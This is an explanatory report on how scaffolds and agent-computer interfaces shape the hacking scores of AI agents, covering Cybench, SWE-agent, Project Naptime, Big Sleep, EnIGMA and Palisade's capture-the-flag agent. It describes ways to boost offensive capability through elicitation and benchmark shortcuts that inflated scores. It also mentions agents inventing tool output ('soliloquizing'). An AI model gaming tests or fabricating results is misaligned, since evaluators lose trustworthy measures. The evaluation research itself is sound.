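# Agent-Computer Interfaces and Abstraction Layers for Offensive-Security AI Agents

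## How a language model is connected to hacking tools

An offensive-security AI agent is a language model that uses software to attempt hacking tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking into a test server. A language model on its own only takes in and produces text, so to act on a computer it needs a scaffold, a program that sends it prompts, carries out the actions it requests, returns the results and determines when the run ends. The agent-computer interface is the part of the scaffold that defines which actions the model can take and how it receives the results. Some interfaces pass the model's commands to the computer unchanged. Others contain an abstraction layer, software that turns a high-level action such as "scan this network" into low-level steps and carries them out.

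AI companies, universities and government institutes build such agents to estimate what an attacker or defender could do with a model. An agent's score depends on both the model and the scaffold, and much of the research since 2024 has tried to determine how much each contributes.

Many of these tests use capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, which are security puzzles where the solver exploits a weakness in a program, a website or a cipher to recover a hidden string, the flag. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 of them from professional-level competitions, in categories that include cryptography, web security and forensics. The fastest human team had needed 2 minutes for the easiest puzzle and 24 hours and 54 minutes for the hardest. CTF challenges suit automatic testing because a program can compare the submitted string with the correct one. They are narrower than real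 intrusions, since each usually exercises one skill and a real attack may chain several flaws together.

### The agent loop

A beginner's puzzle might consist of one text file of scrambled letters. The scaffold sends the model the task description, a list of the available tools and instructions for submitting an answer. The model replies with a request to list the files in the folder. The scaffold runs that command inside a sandbox, an isolated computer where mistakes do no damage, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again. The model then requests the contents of the file and gets back a line of gibberish. It first tries decoding the line as Base64, a common way of writing data as letters and digits, but the result is nonsense. With that failure in the conversation, the model next tests whether every letter was moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet, using a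 few lines of Python that try all 25 possible shifts. One line of the output is plain English and contains the flag. The model submits the flag, and the run ends after five calls to the model.

Zhang and colleagues write this loop as three operations, repeated at each step t:

- Act: rₜ, aₜ = Act(mₜ). The model takes the current memory m and produces a response r, which contains an action a.
- Execute: sₜ, oₜ = Execute(sₜ₋₁, aₜ). The scaffold runs the action, which changes the state s of the environment and returns an observation o.
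- Update: mₜ₊₁ = Update(mₜ, rₜ, oₜ). The scaffold builds the memory for the next step.

The model takes part only in Act. Ordinary software performs the other two operations and determines what m contains. In the puzzle above, the failed decoding was useful only because its output stayed in memory.

### What the designer decides

Designers first choose the agent's tools. Inspect, an open-source testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), includes a simple CTF agent as an example. According to UK AISI's *ReAct Agent* documentation, this agent has a text editor and a shell, a command line that can start almost any other program. Designers can add web search, a debugger or a tool for communicating with remote servers. They also choose how much a single action accomplishes. A shell command may do one small thing, while each action in Incalmo, a system for attacks across many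 hosts, represents a series of commands.

A scanning program can print thousands of lines, but a model accepts a limited amount of text per call (its context window), so the scaffold may cut long output, summarise it or present it a page at a time. The same limit applies to the conversation history. The agent in *Cybench* kept only the original prompt and the last three responses and observations, so anything older was lost unless the model had copied it into its running notes. Inspect has methods that can preserve more, described in UK AISI's *Compaction* documentation. The model can write a summary of the conversation so far, or the scaffold can delete old tool output, drop the oldest messages, or prompt the model to save important findings to files first. By default, compaction starts when the conversation fills 90% of the context window.

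Designers also decide whether the scaffold checks for success during a run. *Cybench* counted a run as solved if the flag appeared in a command's output, even if the model didn't submit it. Inspect can grade a submission immediately and let the model continue after a wrong answer. It allows one submission by default, but its example CTF agent gets three.

Finally, evaluators limit how much an agent can do in each attempt. *Cybench* allowed 15 steps when it gave the agent no hints, with at most 6,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output, where a token is a word or part of one. *BountyBench* (2025), a later test on real-world software, used the same kind of loop but allowed 50 model calls, with up to 8,192 tokens each for input and output. Evaluators can also cap elapsed time, money or the token budget, which is the total number of tokens an agent may read and write in one attempt. According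 to UK AISI's *Setting Limits* documentation, a run that hits a limit still receives a score, nearly always "incorrect". That score doesn't show whether the agent was one command away from the flag or had made no useful progress.

### Origin of the agent-computer interface

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "agent-computer interface" in software engineering, for agents that fix bugs in large code repositories. The paper argues that language models are a new category of user, and that software built for people, including the Linux shell, suits them poorly. A person can skip irrelevant text on a screen without effort, but a model uses memory and computation on every line, and distracting text can lower its performance. A shell also gives no confirmation after many successful edits, so the model has no direct sign that anything changed.

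Yang and colleagues drew four principles from this: actions should be simple, each should accomplish a meaningful amount, feedback should be informative but short, and guardrails should catch errors before they spread. Their file viewer showed 100 lines at a time. Their editing command replaced a range of lines, displayed the result, and rejected any edit that introduced a serious syntax error. Search returned at most 50 results, and if a query matched more, the agent got a suggestion to narrow it.

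OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0% of 300 bug-fixing tasks with this interface and 11.0% with a plain shell. Both agents had a worked demonstration in the prompt. Without it, they solved 16.3% and 7.3%, so the advantage did not come from the demonstration. The comparison favours the new interface in one respect, because Yang and colleagues had tuned it on development tasks but took the shell agent from an earlier framework. They tested the shell agent only with GPT-4 Turbo.

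They also ran ablations, experiments that remove or change one component to see how much it contributed:

| Interface for GPT-4 Turbo | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Full SWE-agent interface | 18.0% |
| No special search commands | 15.7% |
| No syntax check on edits | 15.0% |
| Full history instead of the last five observations | 15.0% |
| File viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| File viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
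| Search results one at a time | 12.0% |
| No special editing command | 10.3% |

A difference of three points is nine tasks out of 300, so luck may account for part of the smaller effects. The most instructive result is that the agent did worse with a search tool that stepped through matches one by one, as people do in a text editor, than with no search tool at all. This happened because the model tended to page through every match until it used up its budget or its context window.

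These figures are from 2024. About a year later, the same team released *mini-swe-agent*, an agent of roughly 100 lines of code whose only tool is the shell and which keeps its full history. It scores above 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks checked by human reviewers. Its developers now consider much of the special interface "not needed at all to build a useful agent". The 74% and the earlier 18% come from different models and different tasks, so comparing them doesn't show how much a tailored interface would add today. The newer result does show that a strong model can score well with only a shell. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) also treats agent-computer interfaces as transitional, but for a different reason. It proposes redesigning the underlying software so that machines can call it directly.

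### Elicitation and repeated attempts

Elicitation means using prompts, tools, budget and attempts to get a model to show its full ability. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists common techniques, including prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line, and generating several answers and keeping the best. According to research that UK AISI cites, such techniques can improve a model as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. A safety test with a careless setup would underestimate what a skilled attacker could achieve after weeks of work on tools and prompts.

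The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score in a given test setup and its score in the best setup known for the same tasks. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites an example from Pimpale and colleagues: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation. Measured against the high-elicitation setup, the gap is 29.2 percentage points. If someone finds a better setup, the gap grows, even though the model and its original score haven't changed.

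Repeated attempts are the simplest form of elicitation. If an agent solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When p is 10%, the chance of at least one success is about 27% with three attempts, about 65% with ten, and just over 90% with 22. Evaluators label such scores @k, so a score @10 counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts solved it.

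An agent's average score on a benchmark doesn't show how its chance of success varies between tasks. If an agent that averages 10% has a 10% chance on every task, its score @10 (the share of tasks it solves at least once in ten attempts) is about 65%, but if it always solves one task in ten and never solves the rest, its score @10 is still 10%. Any other mixture falls between those two values. In *Cybench*, OpenAI's GPT-4o went from 12.5% with one attempt to 17.5% with the best of three, a gain of two tasks out of 40, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed at 17.5%. GPT-4o would have reached about 33% if it had had a 12.5% chance on every task, but it had little or no chance of solving most of the remaining tasks in that setup.

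The formula also requires each attempt to start fresh. When Inspect lets an agent continue after a wrong submission, the agent keeps everything it has learned, including that its answer was wrong, so three such submissions do not measure the same thing as three separate runs.

### A weak model or a weak setup

A model can score low on a hacking test because it lacks the skill, or because the scaffold cut off the line of output that mattered, offered no suitable tool or stopped the run too soon. METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models, calls a failure "spurious" if it is easy to fix and unrelated to ability, such as one caused by a bug that truncates the task instructions. "Real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, have no obvious fix. In its guidelines, METR tells evaluators to read the record of each failed run, fix the spurious failures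 and try again.

However, METR counts a failure as "real" even when a better tool would fix it, if that tool would take a lot of labour to identify or build. It also describes its categories as informed guesses that it has not tested by experiment.

In a companion study, METR (2024) measured some of these effects on 195 general tasks, only two of which were security puzzles. With the same basic scaffold, better training after pretraining raised GPT-4's score from 5% to 30%. Adding more tools and a second model that picked the best of eight proposed actions at each step raised it to 38%, but this increase was not statistically significant. A poor scaffold had a clearer effect, as two publicly available ones did noticeably worse than METR's basic one with the same model.

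Only a controlled comparison can separate the model's effect from the setup's, either by changing the setup while keeping the model, tasks and budget constant, or by changing the model while keeping the setup constant. Google's Project Naptime used the first method when it retested models that had failed at finding vulnerabilities. *Cybench* used both on a small scale. With a pseudoterminal, which lets an agent manage an open terminal session, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 17.5% to 20.0% and GPT-4o's fell from 17.5% to 10.0%, each on the best of three attempts. Claude solved one more puzzle and GPT-4o three fewer, which is too small a change for a firm conclusion, but *Cybench* suggests a plausible reason, which is that the extra freedom also makes the tool more complicated to use.

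If the best setup differs from model to model, giving every model the same one can favor some over others. SWE-bench runs all models in the same minimal shell agent, which fairly compares how well they do with a bare shell but doesn't show how well each could do with a setup of its own. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, accepts this trade-off. Under the guidance, evaluators should keep the scoring identical across models and use the purpose of the test to decide whether prompts and settings may vary.

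Even a study designed to compare scaffolds can also vary the tools they provide. Starace ran five recent models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's score varied by 28 percentage points between scaffolds when Starace excluded runs affected by a software defect, and by 14 points when those runs counted as failures. The results did not support Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. The baseline scaffold, with which Opus scored lowest on the harder tasks, had a web browser, while the other two had web search and a text editor. Some of the 28-point difference may therefore come from the tools rather than from how the scaffolds organised the work.

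## Project Naptime: retesting models that had failed at finding vulnerabilities

In April 2024 Meta published a set of hacking tests on which every language model it tried scored poorly. Later that year two Google researchers let some of the same models reason at length and use tools, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo went from almost zero to a perfect score on one group of tests. Those models are long out of date, but the published tables are still useful because they partly separate the effect of the new interface from the effects of repeated attempts, better crash detection and a clearer prompt.

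### Meta's tests

*CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) tested language models for several security problems. One part measured whether a model could exploit a flaw in a short program, typically about 100 lines long. A generator wrote most of these programs at random so that models could not rely on memorised answers. It also produced a working solution for each program it wrote, which guaranteed that the test could be solved.

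Google later retested two groups of these programs, both involving memory errors. In C and C++, a program can write data outside the space it has set aside and overwrite something else. In the buffer overflow tests, a program copied its input into a fixed-size space (a buffer) without checking the length, so a long input overwrote a nearby number. The model scored 0.5 for changing the number and 1.0 for changing it to a value within a required range. The other group, which Google calls "advanced memory corruption", covered a wider variety of bugs. In these tests, the model scored 1 if it crashed the program and 0 if it didn't.

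The model received the whole source file and had to reply in JSON with a single entry containing the input for the program. It could not write out its reasoning, run the program or see what its input did. Bhatt and colleagues queried each model several times and averaged the scores, which made the measurement steadier, but failed attempts still lowered a model's score.

Most models scored zero on the buffer overflow tests. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models "have a ways to go before performing well on this benchmark" and were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence as they then stood. The researchers noticed that models with better general coding skills scored higher, and suggested that scores would rise as those skills improved.

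This conclusion was about the models themselves, but the tests had measured how they performed in a one-answer format. The benchmark did not require a particular type of system, so other researchers could run the same tests with their own scaffolds.

### Google's principles and tools

Glazunov and Brand (2024) work at Project Zero, a Google team that searches for unknown security flaws. They approved of much of Meta's design. The randomly generated programs guarded against memorisation, and success was unambiguous because a program either crashes or doesn't. But they thought the way Meta posed the tasks made them unrealistically difficult. Meta's format allowed one guess, whereas a human researcher forms, tests and revises hypotheses, often many times.

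One published example shows how much the format demanded. The program treated the first four bytes of its input as a number and the next four as the length of the text that followed. GPT-4 answered with a short string of plain letters. The program read four of those letters as a length of more than a billion characters and rejected the input before reaching the flaw, a mistake that one trial run would have exposed.

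Glazunov and Brand proposed five principles for testing models on this kind of work:

- Space for reasoning: the model should be free to write long explanations, which in their experience led to more accurate results.
- An interactive environment: the model should see what its attempts did, so that it can correct near misses.
- Specialised tools: the model should have equipment like a human researcher's, such as a debugger and a way to run scripts, but not so complicated that it overwhelms the model.
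- Perfect verification: software should be able to check a proposed solution with certainty.
- A sampling strategy: the model should explore different hypotheses in separate attempts. They had hoped that it could weigh several within one attempt, but this turned out to be very inefficient.

Project Naptime, in development since mid-2023, put these principles into practice. The name is a joke about the naps its developers could take while it did their work. Naptime gave the model four tools.

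The code browser shows the source of a named function or variable and lists the places that refer to it. This was more than a 100-line program needed, but the developers meant Naptime for large codebases, where a model cannot read everything. The Python tool runs scripts in a sandbox, so the model can calculate exact values and build complicated inputs instead of guessing them. The debugger runs the target program on an input the model has chosen, pauses it at selected points and shows the values of its variables. The model uses the reporter to declare success or give up. When it declares success, a separate piece of software, the controller, checks whether the target program crashed.

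Naptime's tools imitate a human workflow, whereas SWE-agent's developers started from how models differ from people. Glazunov and Brand acknowledged that a human workflow may not be the best one for a model. They chose it because it let them judge whether the approach was sound and might later allow a comparison with people.

The retest allowed up to 16 steps per attempt. They kept GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo from Meta's paper and added Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also tried Mistral's models but could not get the multi-step agent to work reliably with them, so the published results cover only models that were already competent at using tools.

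### What "up to 20x" compares

Google announced that Naptime had improved scores on the benchmark by "up to 20x". The figure comes from the buffer overflow tests, where the top score rose from 0.05 in Meta's paper to 1.00. GPT-4 Turbo achieved both scores, but the 0.05 is an average over single answers, while the 1.00 counts the best result from 10 or 20 attempts.

Glazunov and Brand also reran Meta's original prompt themselves, with one attempt and with several, which makes a fairer comparison possible:

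| Buffer overflow tests | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Naptime, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 10 attempts | Naptime, 10 attempts | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.99 |

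Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.02 to 0.71 with a single attempt, and more attempts raised it to 1.00. The gain is about 35-fold at one attempt and fivefold at 20, so "20x" understates the first and overstates the second. Multiples are a poor measure when the starting score is this close to zero, because a change of 0.01 in the baseline would alter them drastically.

Lucky guesses inflated the scores for 20 attempts with the original prompt. Every success earned only half marks, which a model could get by producing an input whose length happened to fall within a four-byte range. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.20 by earning half marks on about 40% of the tests. Glazunov and Brand expected scores from such guessing to level off around 0.50, however many attempts a model had. OpenAI's models outscored Google's because their answers varied more, so they hit the right length more often. With Naptime,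 GPT-4 Turbo reached the full score, which required getting the length right and bringing the overwritten number into the required range.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's score at 20 attempts barely rose, from 0.19 to 0.21, perhaps partly because of the prompt. Meta's prompt did not mention that the task involved exploiting a memory error, and Glazunov and Brand left this out of Naptime's prompt too. When they read the records of the runs, they found that the omission was holding back the smaller models. They added a sentence telling the model to find a vulnerability and exploit it to get a score of 1.0, and Gemini 1.5 Flash's score at 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to 0.72. They expected GPT-3.5 Turbo to improve similarly but published no result for it.

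In METR's terms, much of Flash's failure was spurious, since it took one sentence to fix and had little to do with skill at finding flaws. GPT-4 Turbo inferred the unstated goal, so its higher score in the table partly reflects an ability to interpret vague instructions.

Naptime combined room to reason, a set of tools and feedback from each action. Glazunov and Brand did not test a model that could reason freely but had no tools, or one that had only a Python interpreter. GPT-4 Turbo's gain of 0.69 at one attempt is therefore the effect of the whole combination, and the results don't show how much the debugger or the code browser contributed. Palisade Research later tested much simpler agents on capture-the-flag puzzles.

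### Crash detection, attempts and steps

Google reported that the top score on the advanced memory corruption tests rose from 0.24 to 0.76. GPT-4 Turbo scored the 0.76, up from 0.16 in Meta's paper, so the earlier top score must have belonged to a model that Google did not retest.

Part of the increase came from a change to the tests. A program that writes to the wrong place in memory doesn't always crash. It may damage data that it never uses again and finish normally, in which case Meta's test recorded a failure. Glazunov and Brand compiled the programs with AddressSanitizer, a tool that inserts checks into a program and stops it when it makes an invalid memory access. They applied this to the original prompt as well as to Naptime:

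| Advanced memory corruption tests | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Same with AddressSanitizer, 1 attempt | Same with AddressSanitizer, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.60 |

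Crash detection alone, without tools or a second attempt, doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.16 to 0.32. It made the test more accurate by crediting models for triggering flaws that had gone unnoticed. It also made the test somewhat easier, since a model no longer had to cause enough damage to crash an ordinary program.

After this correction, Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's score at one attempt by only 0.04, from 0.32, but raised its score at 20 attempts by 0.34. Increasing the number of attempts from one to 20 added 0.10 without Naptime and 0.40 with it. The tools and the repeated attempts thus made each other more effective, and the share of the total gain credited to each depends on which is added first. Without Naptime, further attempts soon added little, and GPT-4 Turbo gained only 0.02 between ten attempts and 20, compared with 0.07 with Naptime.

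Even with 20 attempts, GPT-4 Turbo solved only 76% of the tests. If it had had a 36% chance on every test, 20 independent attempts would have solved practically all of them, so some tests must have been far harder for it than others. The buffer overflow tests were much more uniform in difficulty. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.40 on them with one attempt and 0.99 with 20, close to what an equal chance on every test would produce.

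Longer attempts also helped. With 32 steps instead of 16, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score at 20 attempts rose from 0.60 to 0.76, matching GPT-4 Turbo's headline score. With 40 attempts of 16 steps, Pro scored 0.68 and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.67. Doubling the length of each attempt therefore raised Pro's score twice as much as doubling the number of attempts. Glazunov and Brand had not searched extensively for the best settings, so these models could probably have scored higher still. Later studies varied the token budget much more widely.

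Gemini 1.5 Pro did not gain from Naptime with one attempt, scoring 0.28 with the original prompt and AddressSanitizer and 0.26 with the tools. The difference is small enough to be chance, but the tools certainly brought no large improvement. Glazunov and Brand attribute limited gains to the environment's complexity. To solve a test, a model must request the source code, write valid Python to build the input, run the program and report the result, and an error at any step can ruin the attempt. They concluded that a model needs a certain level of ability before it can benefit from a complex environment.

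The results support this only in part. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the four models, gained little when given one attempt, as the explanation predicts. But Gemini 1.5 Flash nearly doubled its score, from 0.14 to 0.26, while the larger Pro did not improve. Glazunov and Brand acknowledged that a simpler set of tools might have suited the smaller models better, but they kept the complex one because they expected real-world work to require its flexibility.

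### An unintended easy solution

When Glazunov and Brand reviewed the memory corruption results, they discovered that some of the generated programs had a much easier solution than the planted bug. These programs contained a function that expected a digit or one of a few letters, and an assertion, a check that deliberately stops the program if something is wrong, to enforce this. Any other character set off the assertion, and the test counted that as a crash. They removed the assertion and ran everything again. At 20 attempts, the scores changed as follows, with Naptime's lead measured against the original prompt with AddressSanitizer:

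| Model | Naptime score before | Naptime score after | Naptime's lead before | Naptime's lead after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

GPT-4 Turbo lost more than a quarter of its score and fell slightly behind Gemini 1.5 Pro. The flaw in the tests had therefore inflated the headline figure and changed which model came first. Naptime still gave three of the four models a large advantage on the corrected tests. With only one attempt, however, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored slightly lower with Naptime than without it (0.19 against 0.22 and 0.22 against 0.27, respectively).

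This episode shows a limit of automatic verification, one of Glazunov and Brand's five principles. Every crash the controller confirmed was real, but it could not distinguish whether the model had found the planted memory error or had only typed a character that the program rejected. The researchers found the problem only by reading the results.

Automatic verification still makes repeated attempts practical, because software can pick out the one success in 20 attempts without anyone reading the 19 failures. It also filters out reports that sound convincing but are wrong. Glazunov and Brand regarded this as especially important in security, where people have to investigate every false alarm. They believed this also explained why fuzzing had become far more popular than static analysis. A fuzzer runs a program on many generated inputs and keeps those that cause a crash, while static analysis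 looks for suspicious patterns in the code and often can't show that they matter.

### From isolated puzzles to real software

Glazunov and Brand thought models still needed substantial progress before tools like Naptime would have a meaningful effect on security researchers' daily work. Their tests always contained a bug, and the model always knew how its input would reach the program. In real software, much of the work is finding the right place to look and understanding what an attacker could control in a large system. They compared solving the test puzzles to running a specialised fuzzer on one component during a manual review.

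Google soon moved the project to real software. Naptime became Big Sleep, a collaboration between Project Zero and Google DeepMind, and in autumn 2024 it found a vulnerability in the database engine SQLite. Project Zero (2024) believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding a previously unknown, exploitable memory error in widely used software. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the day they received the report, before it appeared in an official release.

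The team narrowed the search by starting Big Sleep from recent changes to SQLite's code, because attackers often exploit variants of flaws that developers have already fixed. After people removed trivial changes, the agent received the developers' description and the edited lines for each of the others, with a prompt to look for related problems that might remain. This gave the model a concrete theory to start from, which Project Zero considered a better fit for the models of the time than an open-ended search.

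In the successful run, the agent, using Gemini 1.5 Pro, read the change and suspected that SQLite handled certain query conditions incorrectly. It ran a modified version of the developers' own test in the debugger, but the test failed because it needed an extension that this copy of SQLite did not have. The agent worked out the cause from the debugger's short report, which contained the exit code and the error message. It then used the code browser to find a built-in feature that served the same purpose, wrote a new test and eventually crashed the program. Under Meta's one-answer format, the run would have ended when the first test failed.

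The agent found a bug slightly different from the one it had been looking for. SQLite used a special negative value in a field that otherwise held column numbers, and one function did not handle that value, so it could write to memory in front of the intended space. The agent's hypothesis was vague before the crash, but once it had the crash report, it identified the cause and wrote an accurate summary that was almost ready to send to the developers.

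An assertion stopped the program, as in the flawed puzzles, but this one had caught a real memory error. Project Zero had given the agent a version of SQLite with assertions switched on. The released version lacks this check and would have kept running with corrupted memory.

Project Zero then tried to find the bug by fuzzing and failed after 150 CPU-hours. The team acknowledged that the comparison was not entirely fair to fuzzing, because the fuzzer it used is poorly suited to database queries, most of which are invalid if generated blindly. SQLite's regular fuzzing had missed the bug because one setup did not include the affected feature and another contained an older version of the function without the flaw. The team called its results "highly experimental" and thought that a fuzzer built for a specific target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep.

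### Big Sleep in regular use

In 2025 Google credited Big Sleep with stopping an attack. *A summer of security* (Walker, 2025) says the agent used information from Google's threat intelligence team to find a critical SQLite flaw that only attackers knew about and that they were likely to exploit soon. Walker, Google's president of global affairs, believed that no AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a vulnerability before. But SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* reported that Google would not explain how this had happened, so outsiders cannot judge how much of the search the agent did and how far the intelligence had already narrowed it.

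The evidence from 2026 is much better. Since April, Big Sleep has automatically reviewed new code in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It runs once a day and writes a test case to demonstrate each bug. Groß (2026), in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, compared its results from April to September with those of Fuzzilli, a fuzzer that Google built specifically for JavaScript engines and runs continuously:

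| Reports on V8, April to September 2026 | Big Sleep | Fuzzilli |
|---|---|---|
| All bug reports | 441 | 316 |
| Reports classed as vulnerabilities | 95 | 178 |
| Vulnerabilities that led to a fix, without duplicates | 45 | 37 |

In 2024, Project Zero expected target-specific fuzzers like Fuzzilli to match or beat Big Sleep. Two years later, Big Sleep was slightly ahead of Fuzzilli. Groß calls the result roughly a tie, which is reasonable given a difference of eight vulnerabilities. The comparison is between two complete systems, so it doesn't show how much of Big Sleep's progress came from newer models and how much from changes to its tools.

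The table also shows how much work remains after a program has crashed. More than half of Big Sleep's reported vulnerabilities dropped out of the final count, as did almost four-fifths of Fuzzilli's. Some reports described intended behaviour. Others were duplicates, closed together by a single fix, that the sorting software had missed because the same bug can crash a program in slightly different ways. Big Sleep also initially reported many configuration problems, which were legitimate bugs but had little effect on security.

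Only 25% of the vulnerabilities the two systems reported overlapped, although this method tends to underestimate the overlap. In separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, Groß estimated it at roughly 60%. Even at 60%, only one of the two systems could find a substantial share of the vulnerabilities, and Groß recommends using both. Groß could not say which was cheaper per bug, since Google had not tuned either system for cost.

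Chrome's security team has built another agent, which searches the whole browser for vulnerabilities. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes it as a successor to the work on Naptime and Big Sleep. The agent found a flaw more than 13 years old that could have let an attacker read files on a user's computer. The team gave it a knowledge base of Chrome's earlier vulnerabilities and the full history of its code, and encouraged developers to write files explaining which parts of the program should trust which others. This information addresses a difficulty Glazunov and Brand pointed out in 2024, that of knowing where to look and what an attacker controls.

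The newer agent also verifies its findings differently. Naptime ran the program and watched for a crash, whereas Chrome's agent analyses source code "strictly at rest". A second "critic" agent, which has a separate context and reads the developers' files about trust, reviews the work. An automated system then tries to reproduce the bug if the report includes a demonstration. Google reports fewer false positives with this arrangement, but a critic's judgement is less certain than a confirmed crash.

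Some flaws cause no crash that could confirm them. A logic bug makes a program break one of its own implicit rules, for example by showing a file to the wrong user, while the program appears to run normally. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) points out that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic tested four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest methods worked best.

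## Interactive tools or a plain command line for capture-the-flag agents

Naptime's results did not show whether its debugger helped. Two projects from late 2024 took opposite approaches to such tools. Researchers at New York University and several other universities built EnIGMA, a capture-the-flag agent with a debugger and other interactive tools, which stay open and wait for further input. Palisade Research, which studies the hacking abilities of AI models, banned interactive tools from its own agent and reported a higher score than EnIGMA's on the same benchmark. The two tests differed in too many other ways to settle the question, but later experiments have examined debuggers more directly.

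### An agent with only one shell

A debugger pauses the target program and waits for instructions, whereas an ordinary command, such as one that lists a folder, prints its output and exits. If the agent has only one shell, it must close the debugger and lose the paused program to run even a short calculation. Tools for communicating with a server cause the same problem, because closing them ends the connection. According to SWE-agent's *Interactive Agent Tools (IATs)* documentation, agents at the time could not start interactive programs inside their main shell or alongside it.

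A plain shell allows partial workarounds. The agent can start a debugger with a prepared list of commands and read the results once it exits, or write a Python script that connects to a server, sends some data and prints the reply. But it has to plan the whole exchange in advance. For example, if a server sends a new random puzzle on each connection, an agent that disconnects to think will face a different puzzle when it reconnects. Its script must therefore be able to solve any puzzle the server might send.

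EnIGMA extends SWE-agent so that interactive programs run in their own sessions beside the main shell. The agent can pause a program in the debugger, use the shell to work out a value, and then resume the program. The debugging tool is based on GDB, a standard debugger for compiled programs. It has simple commands for starting and stopping a program, stepping through it and setting breakpoints (points where the program pauses), plus a general command that passes any other instruction to GDB. The connection tool has one command for connecting to a server and another for sending it a line of text or raw bytes.

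On 390 challenges from four benchmarks, EnIGMA solved more than three times as many as earlier agents, according to NYU Tandon (2025), the engineering school where much of the EnIGMA team works. That figure compares complete systems, and EnIGMA had prompts written for security tasks as well as interactive tools. When the team tested EnIGMA without the interactive tools, it did worse, according to SWE-agent's documentation, which does not give the size of the drop.

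The team also noticed a failure it called "soliloquizing", in which the model makes up a tool's output instead of waiting for the real output, then bases its next step on the invented result. A better debugger cannot prevent this, because the model never calls the debugger.

### Palisade's plain agent

*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) describes Palisade's agent and its results on InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 high-school-level puzzles from the practice site picoCTF. GPT-4 had solved 40 of 100 when the benchmark came out, and Google DeepMind later reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81. EnIGMA had solved 72 of 100.

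Palisade started from the benchmark's own simple agent, which allowed ten actions, kept a history of the last five and cut each output to 500 characters. Of the 85 puzzles Palisade used, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 26 in one attempt and 43 in ten attempts with this agent.

The team used the records of these runs to improve the agent. The agent had sometimes found the flag but run out of turns before submitting it, so the team raised the limit. They also gave the agent its full history and allowed 3,500 characters per output. They used OpenAI's structured output feature, which makes the model reply in a fixed format, so that the scaffold could use its commands and flags. They installed the programs and Python packages that the model had tried to call, and switched to Kali Linux, a version of Linux made for security testing. To keep the agent simple and reliable, they still didn't let it use text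 editors or any other interactive programs. GPT-4o managed without them by editing files through ordinary commands.

The control loop used ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting". Before choosing each command, the model wrote a thought about what it had seen so far. In the final version, GPT-4o had 30 turns per attempt. Before the twelfth turn, OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length, wrote a plan for the rest of the attempt. The agent got up to five attempts at each puzzle, and the scaffold reset everything between attempts. The agent solved 81 of 85 puzzles, or 95%.

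Palisade also tried a more elaborate search method called Tree of Thoughts. At each step, the agent proposed five actions, tried each in a fresh copy of the environment, and continued from the two most promising results. This did no better than the simpler agent, and the team found that repeated attempts with ReAct worked better on these straightforward puzzles.

The clearest evidence that the scaffold mattered comes from comparing Palisade's agents with each other. When GPT-4o also wrote the plans, so that both agents used the same model, the final agent solved 79 puzzles in up to five attempts, while the original agent solved 43 in ten. The final agent did this without a debugger or any other interactive tool.

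### Comparing 81 of 85 with 72 of 100

Turtayev and colleagues conclude that interactive tools "are not necessary for strong performance". Their result supports this for InterCode-CTF, but it doesn't establish how much better their agent was than EnIGMA, or whether EnIGMA benefited from its interactive tools.

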